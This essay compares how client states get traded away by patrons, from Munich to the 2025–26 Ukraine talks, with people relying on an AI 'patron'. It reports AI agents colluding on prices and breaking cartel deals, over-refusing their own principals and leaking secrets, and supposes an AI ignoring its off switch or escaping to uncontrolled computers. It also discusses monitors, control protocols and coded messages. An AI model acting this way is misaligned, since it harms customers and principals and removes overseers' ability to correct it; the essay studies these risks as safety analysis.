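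Henry tested this on the first Taiwan Strait crisis (September 1954 to April 1955). Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government held Taiwan and small islands off the Chinese mainland, including Quemoy and Matsu. The United States had never publicly guaranteed the small islands, but its officials worried for months that giving them up would look disloyal. Henry chose the case because it should have favoured the older theory. China was the common enemy of the United States and its allies, and the American government was already anxious about its prestige.

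Contrary to the officials' fears, most of the allies urged the United States to make the Nationalists leave the disputed islands, because they did not want a war with China over them. The United States remained committed to Taiwan itself and signed a defence treaty with the Nationalists during the crisis. Henry concludes that US allies were judging whether the United States would protect them without dragging them into a war. In his later book, *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence*, he adds that allies may praise a desertion if they fear escalation more than abandonment.

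One crisis cannot prove a general rule, and a patron's other allies might be much more alarmed if it gave up a client's whole territory, such as Taiwan, rather than small islands. Some wider evidence is consistent with Henry's, however. *Article Review 112* (Henke 2019) discusses work by Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Spindel that also disputes the idea that weaker allies always want their patron to fight elsewhere. For example, European governments at first welcomed the American defence of South Korea in 1950, but later worried that the war would use up American strength or become a world war.

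Past conduct still seems to matter when states choose partners. *Previous commitments & future promises* reports Douglas Gibler's finding that leaders who have broken agreements are less likely to form alliances afterwards. According to *International Reputation and Alliance Portfolios*, states ally with unreliable partners but tend to do so in alliances with many members, where one failure does less harm. This may partly explain why such alliances have the poorer record since 1945.

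Existing allies find it harder to react. The Strategist's *Australia and Japan are stewards of a wavering order* notes that many people expected America's partners to hedge after the United States left Afghanistan without consulting them and its leaders talked of annexing Greenland and making grand bargains with Russia and China. The core allies have not hedged. They may trust the United States more than commentators do, or they may have no other patron strong enough to replace it. Either way, the United States has suffered less for its conduct than the older theory predicts.

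In Henry's argument, the protection a client gets from its patron's other allies depends on whether they think they could face the same danger. If they mainly fear a war, they may press the patron to make a deal, as Britain pressed France in 1938, and R could even be negative. If selling the client pleased them enough to make R equal to −1, the deal in the earlier example would be worth 2 + 1 = 3 to the patron, and fighting would still be worth −3.

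### How often allies drag each other into war

Patrons often say they keep their promises vague because they fear entrapment. Tongfi Kim's 2011 article *Why Alliances Entangle But Seldom Entrap States*, which Rubin discusses, found that entrapment is rare, as did RAND.

Kim defines entrapment more narrowly than many writers do. A state is entangled if an alliance compels it to help in a costly and unprofitable enterprise. It is entrapped only if its ally has also adopted a risky or offensive policy that the alliance agreement did not cover. Every alliance carries some risk of entanglement, since an ally that could never have to fight an unwelcome war would be offering nothing, but entrapment is avoidable. Entrapment is rare partly because this definition excludes cases where a patron fights a ruinous war for a blameless client. But Michael Beckley, writing about American defence pacts in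 2015, argued that even entanglement is largely a myth.

Loopholes in treaties are one reason for these findings. Johnson and Wolford suggest another: clients with doubtful patrons tend to give way in a dispute, so they never test whether they could have pulled the patron in. If so, entrapment may be rare because fear of abandonment keeps clients cautious, and giving every client a firm promise could still be risky. Still, a patron that refuses to promise anything because its client might start a war is guarding against something that has seldom happened, and the client bears the risk of that refusal.

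### When an ally may break its promise

Even a reliable patron might sometimes have good reason to stay out. Rubin argues that an ally is sometimes morally justified in breaking its duty to defend another. He imagines a war between the United States and China in which China threatens to destroy South Korea with nuclear weapons if it joins in, but makes no such threat against the United States. South Korea could add almost nothing to the American defence and might lose most of its 52 million people. He thinks it would be perverse to say that South Korea must fight.

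He also rejects the answer "always", which treats alliances as mere conveniences. States and their citizens often regard promises to allies as binding, and just war theory already assumes that states have duties even in wartime. A state that cared only about its own power could still have good reason to accept a real obligation, since that might be how it gets the help it needs.

Rubin's own view lies between these. Except when its survival or basic security is at stake, an ally may break its duty only if it reasonably believes that its partner is very likely to entrap it soon and has tried in good faith, without success, to change the partner's mind. He imagines a Greek government that secretly plans to provoke a Turkish attack on one of its ships so that France will have to join a war over Cyprus. If French leaders learn of the plan, protest at the highest level and fail to change Greece's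 mind, France may stay out of the war.

He defends this in two ways. First, Greece has wronged France by exploiting its promise, and so forfeits its right to help until it gives up the plan. Second, the rule should help prevent wars if both allies know it in advance, because a state that expects to fight alone has less reason to provoke one. He answers the objection that nobody can be certain of an ally's intentions by arguing that the law of war already distinguishes between striking an enemy who is about to attack and one who might attack some day.

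The rule is sensible, but a client should not expect much safety from it. The patron decides whether its own belief is reasonable and whether it has protested enough, and it has an obvious interest in the answer. Forfeiture also punishes the wrong people, because if a reckless government provokes an invasion, its citizens suffer most from the patron's absence, and many of them may have known nothing of the plan.

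The exception for survival is even more troubling. If Georges Bonnet sincerely believed in 1938 that a war for Czechoslovakia would destroy France, then France might have had a moral excuse for deserting a client that had provoked nobody. A rival strong enough to threaten the client's existence will often be strong enough to threaten the patron's too, so the exception may apply in the very cases the client wanted a protector for.

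### What each device needs in order to work

A public pledge constrains a government only if someone can punish it for breaking its promise, as Parliament could in September 1939. An AI system has no voters. Its developers or a government could punish it instead, but only if they would find out about a broken promise and could still retrain the system or switch it off. They would lose that power under a deal that ended human control.

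A patron can signal commitment through sunk costs, meaning resources it spends and cannot recover. This convinces observers only if they know how much the patron valued those resources. A billion dollars spent on a base is a sacrifice for most governments, but people might have no idea how much an advanced AI valued the computing power it gave up. Sunk costs also give the patron no reason to stay, because the resources are gone whether it stays or leaves.

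Tripwire troops work because their deaths would cause grief and anger at home, but a patron that could replace its losses might feel neither. An AI able to run many copies of itself, for example, would not necessarily care if one were destroyed. A force large enough to change the outcome of a fight does not depend on public anger, because it improves the patron's chance of winning, which would matter to an AI as much as to a state.

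Concern for its reputation gives a patron reason to keep its promises only if it expects to need other partners later. Those partners must also find out what it did, see themselves in the client's place and have somewhere else to turn. A patron that expects no important bargains after the present one has little reason to protect its reputation, however well it has behaved until then. In *AI 2027*, for example, Safer-4 and its rival intend their settlement to last forever.

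Some of the motives that lead allies to keep their promises don't depend on being watched. Rubin notes that a state may keep a promise because its leaders think it right, and a patron may also simply want what its client wants. An AI could have either motive. But Leeds found that many broken promises followed changes in a state's power or in how it makes policy, and such changes could come quickly in an AI whose abilities are growing and whose developers keep retraining it. People who had good grounds to trust such a patron when it made its promise would need to check after each change whether they still did.

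## What a protected party can do to avoid being traded away

A client has little influence over how honourable its patron is, but it can change the patron's incentives. In the inequality used so far, the patron stands firm if pV − C > G − R. With the starting values (V = 10, p = 0.5, C = 8, G = 2 and R = 3), it trades the client away. Most of the ways a client can change these incentives also give the rival a reason to strike early or make the patron wish it had a different ally.

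### Forces that can hold until help comes

An army that can hold out raises p, the chance that the defence succeeds. It also gives the patron time to act, since a patron that needs weeks to decide and mobilise cannot save a country that falls in days.

In February 2022 many Western officials expected Russia to take Kyiv within days, and their governments had sent Ukraine mostly light weapons, such as shoulder-fired anti-tank missiles. After Ukrainian troops drove the Russians back from the capital, Western governments sent heavy artillery, and later tanks and fighter aircraft. Their obligations to Ukraine had not changed, but they had seen that it could fight, which Czechoslovakia never had the chance to show in 1938.

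No Western government sent an army, chiefly because Russia has nuclear weapons and C could have been enormous. But a capable client also gives its patron a third option, letting the client fight alone. Suppose the client has a 40 percent chance of winning by itself and an 80 percent chance with the patron's army. With the other values unchanged, joining the war is worth 8 − 8 = 0 to the patron and trading the client away is worth −1. Staying out is worth 4 − 3 = 1, where the 3 is the loss from breaking its promise. The patron therefore does best by staying out, so it doesn't trade the client away, but it doesn't send its army either.

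McCallion (2024), in *Grand strategy*, calls it buck-passing when a state stands aside while others bear the burden of opposing a threat. He thinks this is often a state's first choice. He also wants the United States to cut its commitments abroad, partly because clients who feel safe neglect their own forces. A client that arms itself will be harder to conquer, but its patron may find it easier to leave. Arming also takes years, and a rival that sees the balance shifting may attack before the client is ready.

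### The patron's weapons on the client's soil

A client can ask its patron for troops. A small force raises R, and a large one raises both R and p. The client can also ask for the patron's weapons, which may deter a rival quickly, but the patron still owns them and can bargain them away.

In 1962, Fidel Castro's government let the Soviet Union station nuclear missiles in Cuba because it feared an American invasion. When the United States discovered the missiles, it imposed a naval blockade and considered invading, so they almost caused the war they were supposed to prevent. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then agreed to remove them in return for an American promise not to invade. He did not consult Castro, who learned of the deal from the news. President Kennedy also secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, without telling the Turkish government.

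The missiles had raised both p and G, because the rival would now make concessions to have them removed. Cuba did not fare badly, because the United States has not invaded it since. But the two patrons had settled a matter of life and death for their clients without consulting either.

### A second guarantor

If two guarantors each have a 50 percent chance of keeping their word and decide independently, the client has a 75 percent chance that at least one will fight. If the second has promised to act only when the first does, as the Soviet Union did with Czechoslovakia, that chance cannot exceed 50 percent.

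In 1839 Britain, France, Prussia, Austria and Russia guaranteed Belgium's neutrality. In return, Belgium accepted permanent neutrality, which barred it from making alliances of its own. When Germany, Prussia's successor, invaded in 1914, Britain went to war over the invasion. Most of Belgium was occupied for four years, but it recovered its independence and its territory.

A second guarantor raises p and spreads C over more countries, but it can lower R, because each guarantor can blame the other for doing nothing. Each may also leave the fighting to the other. If having a partner cut each one's chance of fighting from 50 percent to below about 29 percent, the client would be worse off than with a single guarantor. Looking for a second guarantor is also usually a sign of distrust, and the first may see it that way.

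### Threatening to build nuclear weapons

In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from South Korea, about 20,000 soldiers, against the wishes of President Park Chung-hee. His government began a secret nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. In 1975 Park said publicly that South Korea would have to build its own weapons if it lost American nuclear protection.

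Such a threat raises R, because a patron that deserts its client would then face a new nuclear state in a dangerous region as well as damage to its reputation. With the starting values, the patron would stand firm if this added more than 2 to its loss.

But the patron can respond by pressing its client to end the programme instead of strengthening the alliance. American officials threatened to withhold financing for a South Korean power reactor and warned that the whole security relationship was at risk. South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and cancelled the French order early in 1976. Jimmy Carter took office in 1977 planning to withdraw the remaining ground troops, and critics warned that this might revive the programme. He suspended the withdrawal in 1979, mainly because new intelligence showed that North Korea's army was larger than the Americans had thought.

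South Korea gave up its nuclear weapons programme and kept American protection, though it is hard to tell how far the two were connected. The threat to build a weapon probably worked as well as it did because the United States already had a large stake in the country. A less valuable ally might have lost its protector. A rival also has good reason to attack before the first weapon is ready.

### Insisting on a seat at the talks

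A seat at the negotiations matters most if the client can spoil a deal it dislikes, because G then depends on the client's consent. Suppose the rival's offer is worth 2 to the patron if the client complies but −1 if the client fights on. If the patron thinks the chance of refusal is above two-thirds, G is negative and the patron will reject the offer.

South Korea's first president, Syngman Rhee, had this kind of power in 1953. He opposed the armistice that the United States was negotiating with China and North Korea because it left the country divided. In June he released some 27,000 North Korean prisoners, which wrecked the agreed terms for exchanging them. American officers had prepared a plan to remove him, and in July Chinese troops launched a large offensive aimed mostly at South Korean divisions. But the Americans needed his cooperation. He never signed the armistice, but he promised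 not to obstruct it and received a defence treaty, economic aid and a larger army.

South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, tried something similar in 1972 and failed. His government had a delegation at the official peace talks in Paris, but Henry Kissinger negotiated the draft agreement in private talks with North Vietnam. Thieu rejected the draft because it left North Vietnamese troops in the South. President Nixon threatened to sign without him, but promised in writing to respond with full force if the North broke the agreement. Thieu, whose army could not continue for long without American supplies, gave in. In 1973 Congress prohibited further American combat in the region, and in 1975 North Vietnam conquered the South.

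A highly dependent client may do better with quieter methods. Peh and colleagues think it is almost impossible for such a client to use the threat to defect. They recommend consulting the patron early about what the client could not publicly support, and recruiting other countries and international organisations, which makes it more damaging for the patron to act alone. The client should present this as a defence of the alliance, so the patron does not mistake it for a search for new friends. Peh and colleagues were writing about clients afraid of a patron's war, but a client that fears its patron will make peace at its expense could use the same methods to raise R.

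### What Ukraine received in 1994

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads, and on 5 December 1994 it signed the Budapest Memorandum with Russia, the United States and Britain.

The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not to use force against it except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter, and not to coerce it economically. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against it unless Ukraine joined a nuclear power in attacking them or their allies. If someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, they would seek help for it from the UN Security Council, where all three have a veto. They would consult if questions arose about these commitments.

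None of the other signatories to the 1994 Budapest Memorandum promised to defend Ukraine. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances" because they thought "guarantees" would imply a duty to fight, although the Ukrainian and Russian texts use a word that means "guarantees". The American government never submitted the memorandum to the Senate as a treaty.

Russia broke its promises when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it invaded in 2022. Vladimir Putin argued in 2014 that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state, with which Russia had signed nothing binding. By that reasoning, any government could cancel its promises to a neighbour whose politics it disliked. Ukraine asked for the promised consultations in 2014, but Russia's foreign minister would not attend. The United States and Britain did not clearly violate the text by staying out of the fighting, because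 they had promised little, as Britain had in 1938.

The warheads gave Ukraine bargaining power, and it might have held out for better terms before giving them up. Some people think it should have kept them, but it would have needed time and money to gain control of them, and would have faced heavy pressure from both Washington and Moscow in the meantime.

### Who has been in the room since 2025

American and Russian ministers met in Riyadh in February 2025 without Ukraine. In March the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing for about a week, until Ukraine accepted a proposed ceasefire. In November a 28-point American draft peace plan leaked. It would have required Ukraine to withdraw from the part of Donetsk region it still held, limit its army to 600,000 troops and give up joining NATO. Ukraine and its European supporters objected, and the Americans revised the draft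 in talks with Ukrainian officials.

American-mediated talks between Ukraine and Russia stopped in February 2026, shortly before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The next round took place in Abu Dhabi in November. *US to mediate trilateral talks with Ukraine, Russia in Abu Dhabi* (Holland, 2026) listed the subjects as an end to the war, post-war security agreements and de-escalation. No Europeans took part (YAC News, 2026, *Russia demands talks on crippling NATO before Ukraine ceasefire*).

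| Meeting | United States | Russia | Ukraine | Europeans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riyadh, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Alaska, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Abu Dhabi, 10–11 November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moscow, 12 November 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Berlin, 19 November 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 (with China) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
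| By video, 4 December 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Proposed next round | Yes | Not agreed | Yes | Yes |

On 4 December Ukraine, the EU, NATO and five European governments called on Russia to agree a date for talks that would include Europe, and thanked President Trump and his team for their work (The Brussels Times, *Ukraine peace talks urged*, 2026). This closely resembles the method Peh and colleagues recommend, because the Europeans asked for a place in the negotiations while praising the patron that had been negotiating without them.

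Nowakowsky's *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism* (2026) describes the position on 7 December. The proposed format had separate groups on territory, ceasefire monitoring, guarantees for Ukraine and European security. Russia had not accepted it, and nobody had set a date. According to *Расторгнуть контакт*, an article by Рублев and Фенин (2026) in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, Russia instead offered the EU direct consultations, which the EU declined, although it expected to join the next round.

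### The guarantees on offer

At the Berlin meeting, Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and one of his two main envoys, said any guarantee for Ukraine would follow NATO's Article 5 and that he thought the Russians were now comfortable with this. President Volodymyr Zelensky answered, "I'm not sure we have the same understanding of Article 5." He took it to mean partner forces on Ukrainian soil, as Meduza reported in *Zelensky questions whether Kyiv and Washington mean the same thing* (2026).

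The wording of Article 5 does not require that, but NATO countries near Russia have both the treaty and allied troops on their territory, and Zelensky was describing what they have. The United States has ruled out sending soldiers or opening bases in Ukraine as part of the guarantees, according to *САД искључују слање војника и отварање војних база у Украјини* (Вуковић, 2026), an article in the Serbian newspaper Politika. European countries are considering a multinational force, which Russia rejects.

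Kushner argues that a credible guarantee, along with arrangements to prevent accidental clashes, could "dramatically reduce the risk of another war". He has also said that the guarantee would go to Congress and must be unlikely ever to be used. He agrees with Zelensky that it must be specific and in writing, DeCamp reports in *Kushner Doubles Down on Push for NATO-Style Security Guarantees for Ukraine* (2026). But Zoria wrote in *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine* (2026) that Ukraine had not seen a single written commitment.

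Approval by Congress would raise R well above its 1994 level, because a later president would find such a promise harder to disown. The condition that the guarantee should be unlikely to be used is ambiguous. The Americans may want the guarantee to be strong enough to deter Russia, or they may be willing to give it only if they don't expect to have to honour it. A rival who believed the second would have less reason to be deterred. Ukraine still regards NATO membership as the clearest guarantee.

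Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, contradicted Kushner the day after the Berlin meeting. He said that guarantees could be discussed once Ukraine accepted that it would never join NATO, and he also ruled out any "quasi-membership" (Xinhua, *Ukraine must rule out NATO membership before discussing security guarantees, Russia says*, 2026). Russia treats guarantees mainly as a matter of its own security and has long presented NATO's expansion as a threat. According to *Peace Talks or a New Map of Europe?* (Lippold, 2026), an essay strongly critical of Moscow, Russia also wants all of the Donbas, including land it has not captured, and wants NATO to withdraw to its 1997 positions.

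European governments want to keep economic pressure on Russia until the war ends, and are preparing a way to restore sanctions at once if Russia breaks an agreement. The United States has already relaxed some restrictions on Russian energy. NV's *Trump team's NATO-style Ukraine security proposal raises cautious hopes in Europe* (2026) reports that some Europeans are hopeful about the American guarantee but fear it will require concessions to Russia. One American scenario reportedly offered Ukraine full NATO membership if it handed over the rest of the Donbas, and another would have frozen the war along the current line, according to h.ua's Ukrainian news digest *Росія відкинула «квазічленство» України в НАТО як форму гарантій безпеки* (2026).

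### How far the comparison with Munich holds

The comparison between these talks and Munich is reasonable on the question of land. Czechoslovakia gave up its fortified borders in return for a guarantee that never became a treaty. When the 28-point draft appeared, the part of Donetsk region that Ukraine still held included its strongest defensive line in the east. Losing that line would lower p, so a guarantee given in exchange for the land would have to be stronger than one given without the exchange, and it would have to be in force before Ukrainian troops left.

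UNN's *The Trump administration wants Ukraine and Russia to reach a peace agreement* (2026) relays media reports that Washington was pressing Kyiv to settle by January 2027 because it worried that a new Congress might support Ukraine more strongly. If this is right, Ukraine has a reason not to hurry, since its position could improve with time.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. Czechoslovakia was absent from the Munich talks and gave in without fighting. Ukraine took part in the Abu Dhabi talks, has been fighting a full-scale war for almost five years, and can refuse terms that its patron favors. Its European supporters disagree openly with Washington, whereas Britain and France acted together against Czechoslovakia. No country has a treaty duty to fight for Ukraine, as France did for Czechoslovakia.

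The patrons also face a different risk. Britain and France feared German bombers, but a war with Russia could become nuclear, so today's patrons would have a stronger reason for caution even if they cared more about Ukraine. American negotiators can also fairly say that a long war is killing Ukrainians and that refusing to negotiate has not recovered the lost land. Their critics doubt that Putin would keep an agreement. Kushner has called him a "grandmaster of politics" who wants peace, and Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, replied that Kushner had taken in "all the Russian narratives". British ministers had the same disagreement about Hitler and could not settle it by studying what he said.

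### Control over chips and the off switch

People who relied on an AI patron would start with an advantage no client state has had, because they would have built the patron and would own the machines it ran on. Researchers have published several proposals for keeping such an advantage. These mostly address accidents, misuse or deceptive AI, so applying them to bargains between AIs takes some inference.

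*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms. Officials can detect large data centres, count chips and deny people access to them, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. One option the paper discusses would require several parties to approve a risky task before a large group of chips could run it.

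Control of this kind could raise R for an AI patron, since people could switch it off if it traded them away. This threat has the same weakness as a client's threat to leave its protector, because people who shut down a friendly AI would face its rivals alone. They would willingly do that only if the deal were worse for them than having no patron, so the off switch would protect them from ruinous deals but do little to prevent less harmful ones.

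A friendly AI might also have reasons to accept the off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and colleagues, 2017) analyses an AI that wants what people want but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, or propose the action and let a human stop it. Suppose the action has a 60 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 percent chance of doing 10 units of harm. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If people always judge correctly, asking first is worth 6, because they stop the action when it would do harm.

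If people make the wrong judgment a fraction e of the time, asking is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4. If the AI is 95 percent sure that the action is good, e must be below 0.05. In this simple case, people have to be wrong less often than the AI expects to be, which limits how much more capable than people the AI can be. A much more capable AI could want to ignore the switch out of kindness, because it thought people would only hurt themselves by using it. The proposal also assumes that the AI can't move to computers people don't control, as Agent-4 did in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

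### Several independently built systems

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could use very capable AIs safely by making it hard for them to collude. This would mean giving competing systems different information and roles, letting some criticise what others proposed, and keeping them from remembering earlier tasks or communicating freely.

People who rely on one AI system for protection could use others as second guarantors, or at least as independent advisers. Suppose each of three AIs would fail to report a harmful deal 20 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together only 0.8 percent of the time. But if there is a 10 percent chance that a shared flaw stops all three from reporting the deal, they fail together about 10 percent of the time, even if each one's overall failure rate is still 20 percent. A third system trained on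 the same data by the same methods would therefore add much less protection than one that was truly different.

The advisers don't all have to be as capable as the patron. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris, Sachan and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which a stronger model wrote programs and tried to slip in hidden flaws. A weaker model that the researchers trusted looked for suspicious programs, and people could closely examine only a few. This works as long as the weaker model can notice something odd, even if it could not have written the program. Drexler's approach allows for a wider gap in capability, because the systems checking one another could all be far more capable than people. People would still need to understand the dispute well enough to decide which system was right, and they would need to be able to offer each system at least as much as the other systems could.

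### Negotiations that people can read

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell, Kaufmann et al., 2024) proposes giving AI agents identifiers, monitoring them as they work and logging what they do. If people required this of every AI that negotiated for them, they would have a record of who had offered what. An AI would also find it harder to hold private talks like Kissinger's, provided that people controlled every channel it could use to communicate.

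A record of the messages would not show why an AI made a concession, but its reasoning might. Many current models reason in ordinary language before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) urge developers to preserve this readable reasoning and study how well monitoring it catches bad intentions. They call this opportunity for monitoring fragile, because further training could make the reasoning less readable or less honest, and new designs might not reason in words at all.

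Reading a negotiation helps only if people, or weaker AIs that they trust, can follow the argument and spot a coded message. It also slows the negotiation down. People could insist that no agreement take effect until they had examined it, but a rival under no such rule might use the delay to gain strength, or set a deadline that left no time to read. The rule would work best if it bound both sides.

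### Checking agreements through hardware

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) describes one way to hold both sides to an agreement. It is meant to let governments check that nobody is training a larger AI than they had agreed to allow. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would check whether the fingerprints from a random sample of chips matched this record.

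Sampling makes this practical. If a cheat used 1 percent of the chips for a forbidden project and each of those chips held evidence of it, inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The odds are about the same whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million, as long as the inspectors know where all of them are. Such checks could expose a violation without the patron having to complain on people's behalf, a protection that no treaty gave the Native nations at Ghent.

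The method leaves people less dependent on what an AI tells them, but it still works only if the gap in ability between people and AIs is not too large. The chips have to resist tampering by AIs more capable than the ones people had when designing the chips. People also need to build and inspect the chips themselves, or with AIs they have separate reason to trust. Even then, inspectors can check only the agreement people know about. In *AI 2027*, an inspector could have confirmed that every chip was genuine without learning of the secret deal the chips enforced.

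## How AI agents behave today when they deal with one another for people

Chip inspections and logs would matter less if people knew that an AI negotiator stays loyal to its principal, the person or body it acts for, when another AI offers it a deal. The views about AI described so far make different assumptions about whether it does. People can now observe some of this behaviour, because companies and researchers have begun sending AI agents to haggle, set prices and compete with one another.

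### Bargaining for buyers and sellers

The most realistic experiment is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), which the company ran among its own staff in December 2025. Its AI, Claude, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a $100 budget. For a week, Claude agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals, and the employees could not intervene. In the version of the market where people exchanged the goods afterwards, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

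Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and in another run Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

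People with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other. Seventeen preferred Opus's results and eleven preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference either.

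The danger here for people who rely on a friendly AI is that it may be too weak to serve them well. Nothing suggests that the Haiku agents were disloyal, but the people they represented still did worse and could not tell. All the agents were versions of Claude trading for colleagues, so the experiment provides little evidence about how rivals would treat each other.

Other studies differ on how much a stronger model helps. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger versions of the Chinese model Qwen got better deals as both buyers and sellers, and the seller's model affected the result more than the buyer's. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and its results.

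Even capable agents can waste much of what their principals could have gained. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had language models bargain over supply contracts and compared their results with those calculated for perfectly rational bargainers. The agents reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time but took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the rational bargainers. With losses from delay counted, the agents secured 66.2 percent of the possible gain, against 96.4 percent for the rational bargainers. Delay destroyed the missing value and neither side got it, so this was not betrayal.

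*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) helps explain such results. Its agents accurately inferred what the other side wanted, but often made concessions without getting something they valued in return. The opening offers largely determined the final terms. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) reviews research that likewise found that models tend to concede where a human would hold out, and that a persistent opponent can exploit them. Someone who saw only the final terms might mistake these concessions for a betrayal of the person the agent represented.

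### Keeping a principal's secrets

A person who sends an agent to sell a car may tell it the lowest price they would take. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested whether agents protect such information while the other party probes, flatters and issues ultimatums. They also included reasonable requests from the person the agent represents, such as summarising that person's own notes, so that an agent could not do well by refusing everything. They ran 13 models on 36 core cases, each under three sets of instructions.

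Nine of the models harmed their principal's interests in no more than about 20 percent of trials. Three did so in at least 53.6 percent, mostly by refusing their own principal's requests, as a patron might refuse to help its client. Those three leaked secrets in only 3 percent of trials, compared with 12 percent for the nine. Li and Shi tried both written rules and further training, but found that reducing leaks tended to increase refusals.

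Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, measured leaks more finely. A second model read each agent's reply and tried to reconstruct the principal's private facts. The leakage score was

L = Σ(w × s) / Σw

where w is a fact's importance, from 1 to 3, and s is how fully the other side could recover it, from 0 to 1. Suppose a tenant wants to hide a maximum rent with a weight of 3, a moving date with a weight of 2 and a dislike of the other flats with a weight of 1. A reply that reveals only the maximum rent scores 3/6, or 50 percent.

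The researchers also planted misleading claims in some of the material and checked whether agents still chose the best option for the people they represented. They then trained small models by having them practise against another model that tried to extract secrets.

| Model | Private information leaked | Best option chosen despite misleading claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | 87.9% |
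| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 19.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 5.6% | 71.3% |

False or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1 percent of replies, about as often before training as after it, so the trained models had not simply learned to lie. Training a model in mathematics did not consistently make it more loyal, so developers probably have to train for loyalty directly.

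Both experiments tested agents with pressure and tricks but gave them nothing to gain by betraying the people they represented. The leaks would still matter to people whose patron was bargaining for them, because a rival that knew the least they would accept would have little reason to offer more.

### Price-fixing that nobody ordered

Sellers profit at their customers' expense when they all keep prices high, and pricing programs can produce this result without any agreement. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes experiments in which simple programs, learning only from their own past profits, settled on prices above the competitive level. It also cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that where two firms were each other's only local competition, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

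Language models can also collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses work by Fish and colleagues, who say they were the first to look for collusion in language models that nobody had told to collude. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) put nine models in simulated markets with two or three sellers, and some of the models kept prices above the competitive level. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by models divided markets among themselves without exchanging messages.

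A pricing agent that keeps prices high serves its principal, who profits at the customers' expense. The customers are outside an arrangement that suits everyone in it, which is where Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to be. Having their own agents may not protect customers. *Institutional AI* also cites work in which online platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping agents. The shoppers lost out even though nobody had made an agreement and their agents were still acting for them.

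Agents that can talk to one another also make explicit deals, and break them. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, runs a simulation in which AI agents manage competing vending machines for a year, with the final bank balance as the only measure of success. In July 2026 it ran the simulation with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. The models could email one another under pseudonyms and started to coordinate prices after learning that they would compete on a busy street, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The Japanese site TechFeed adds that the agents knew their competitors were AIs but not which models they were.

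Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes AI agents that were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. One of them, Sol, proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. This gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin and could draw customers from the other agents. Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

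In a vending simulation, models from different developers agreed within a few messages to profit at other people's expense, but nothing made them keep the agreement, which supports Gatlen Culp's doubts about whether AIs could enforce their bargains. This is weak evidence about more important deals, because a vending agent loses little by cheating. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) also cautions that a simulation does not prove a model would act this way in a live business.

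Models differ in how readily they start such schemes. When Claude Fable 5 competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, according to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* by Andon Labs. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap that wide would appear about one time in ten even if both models were equally likely to collude.

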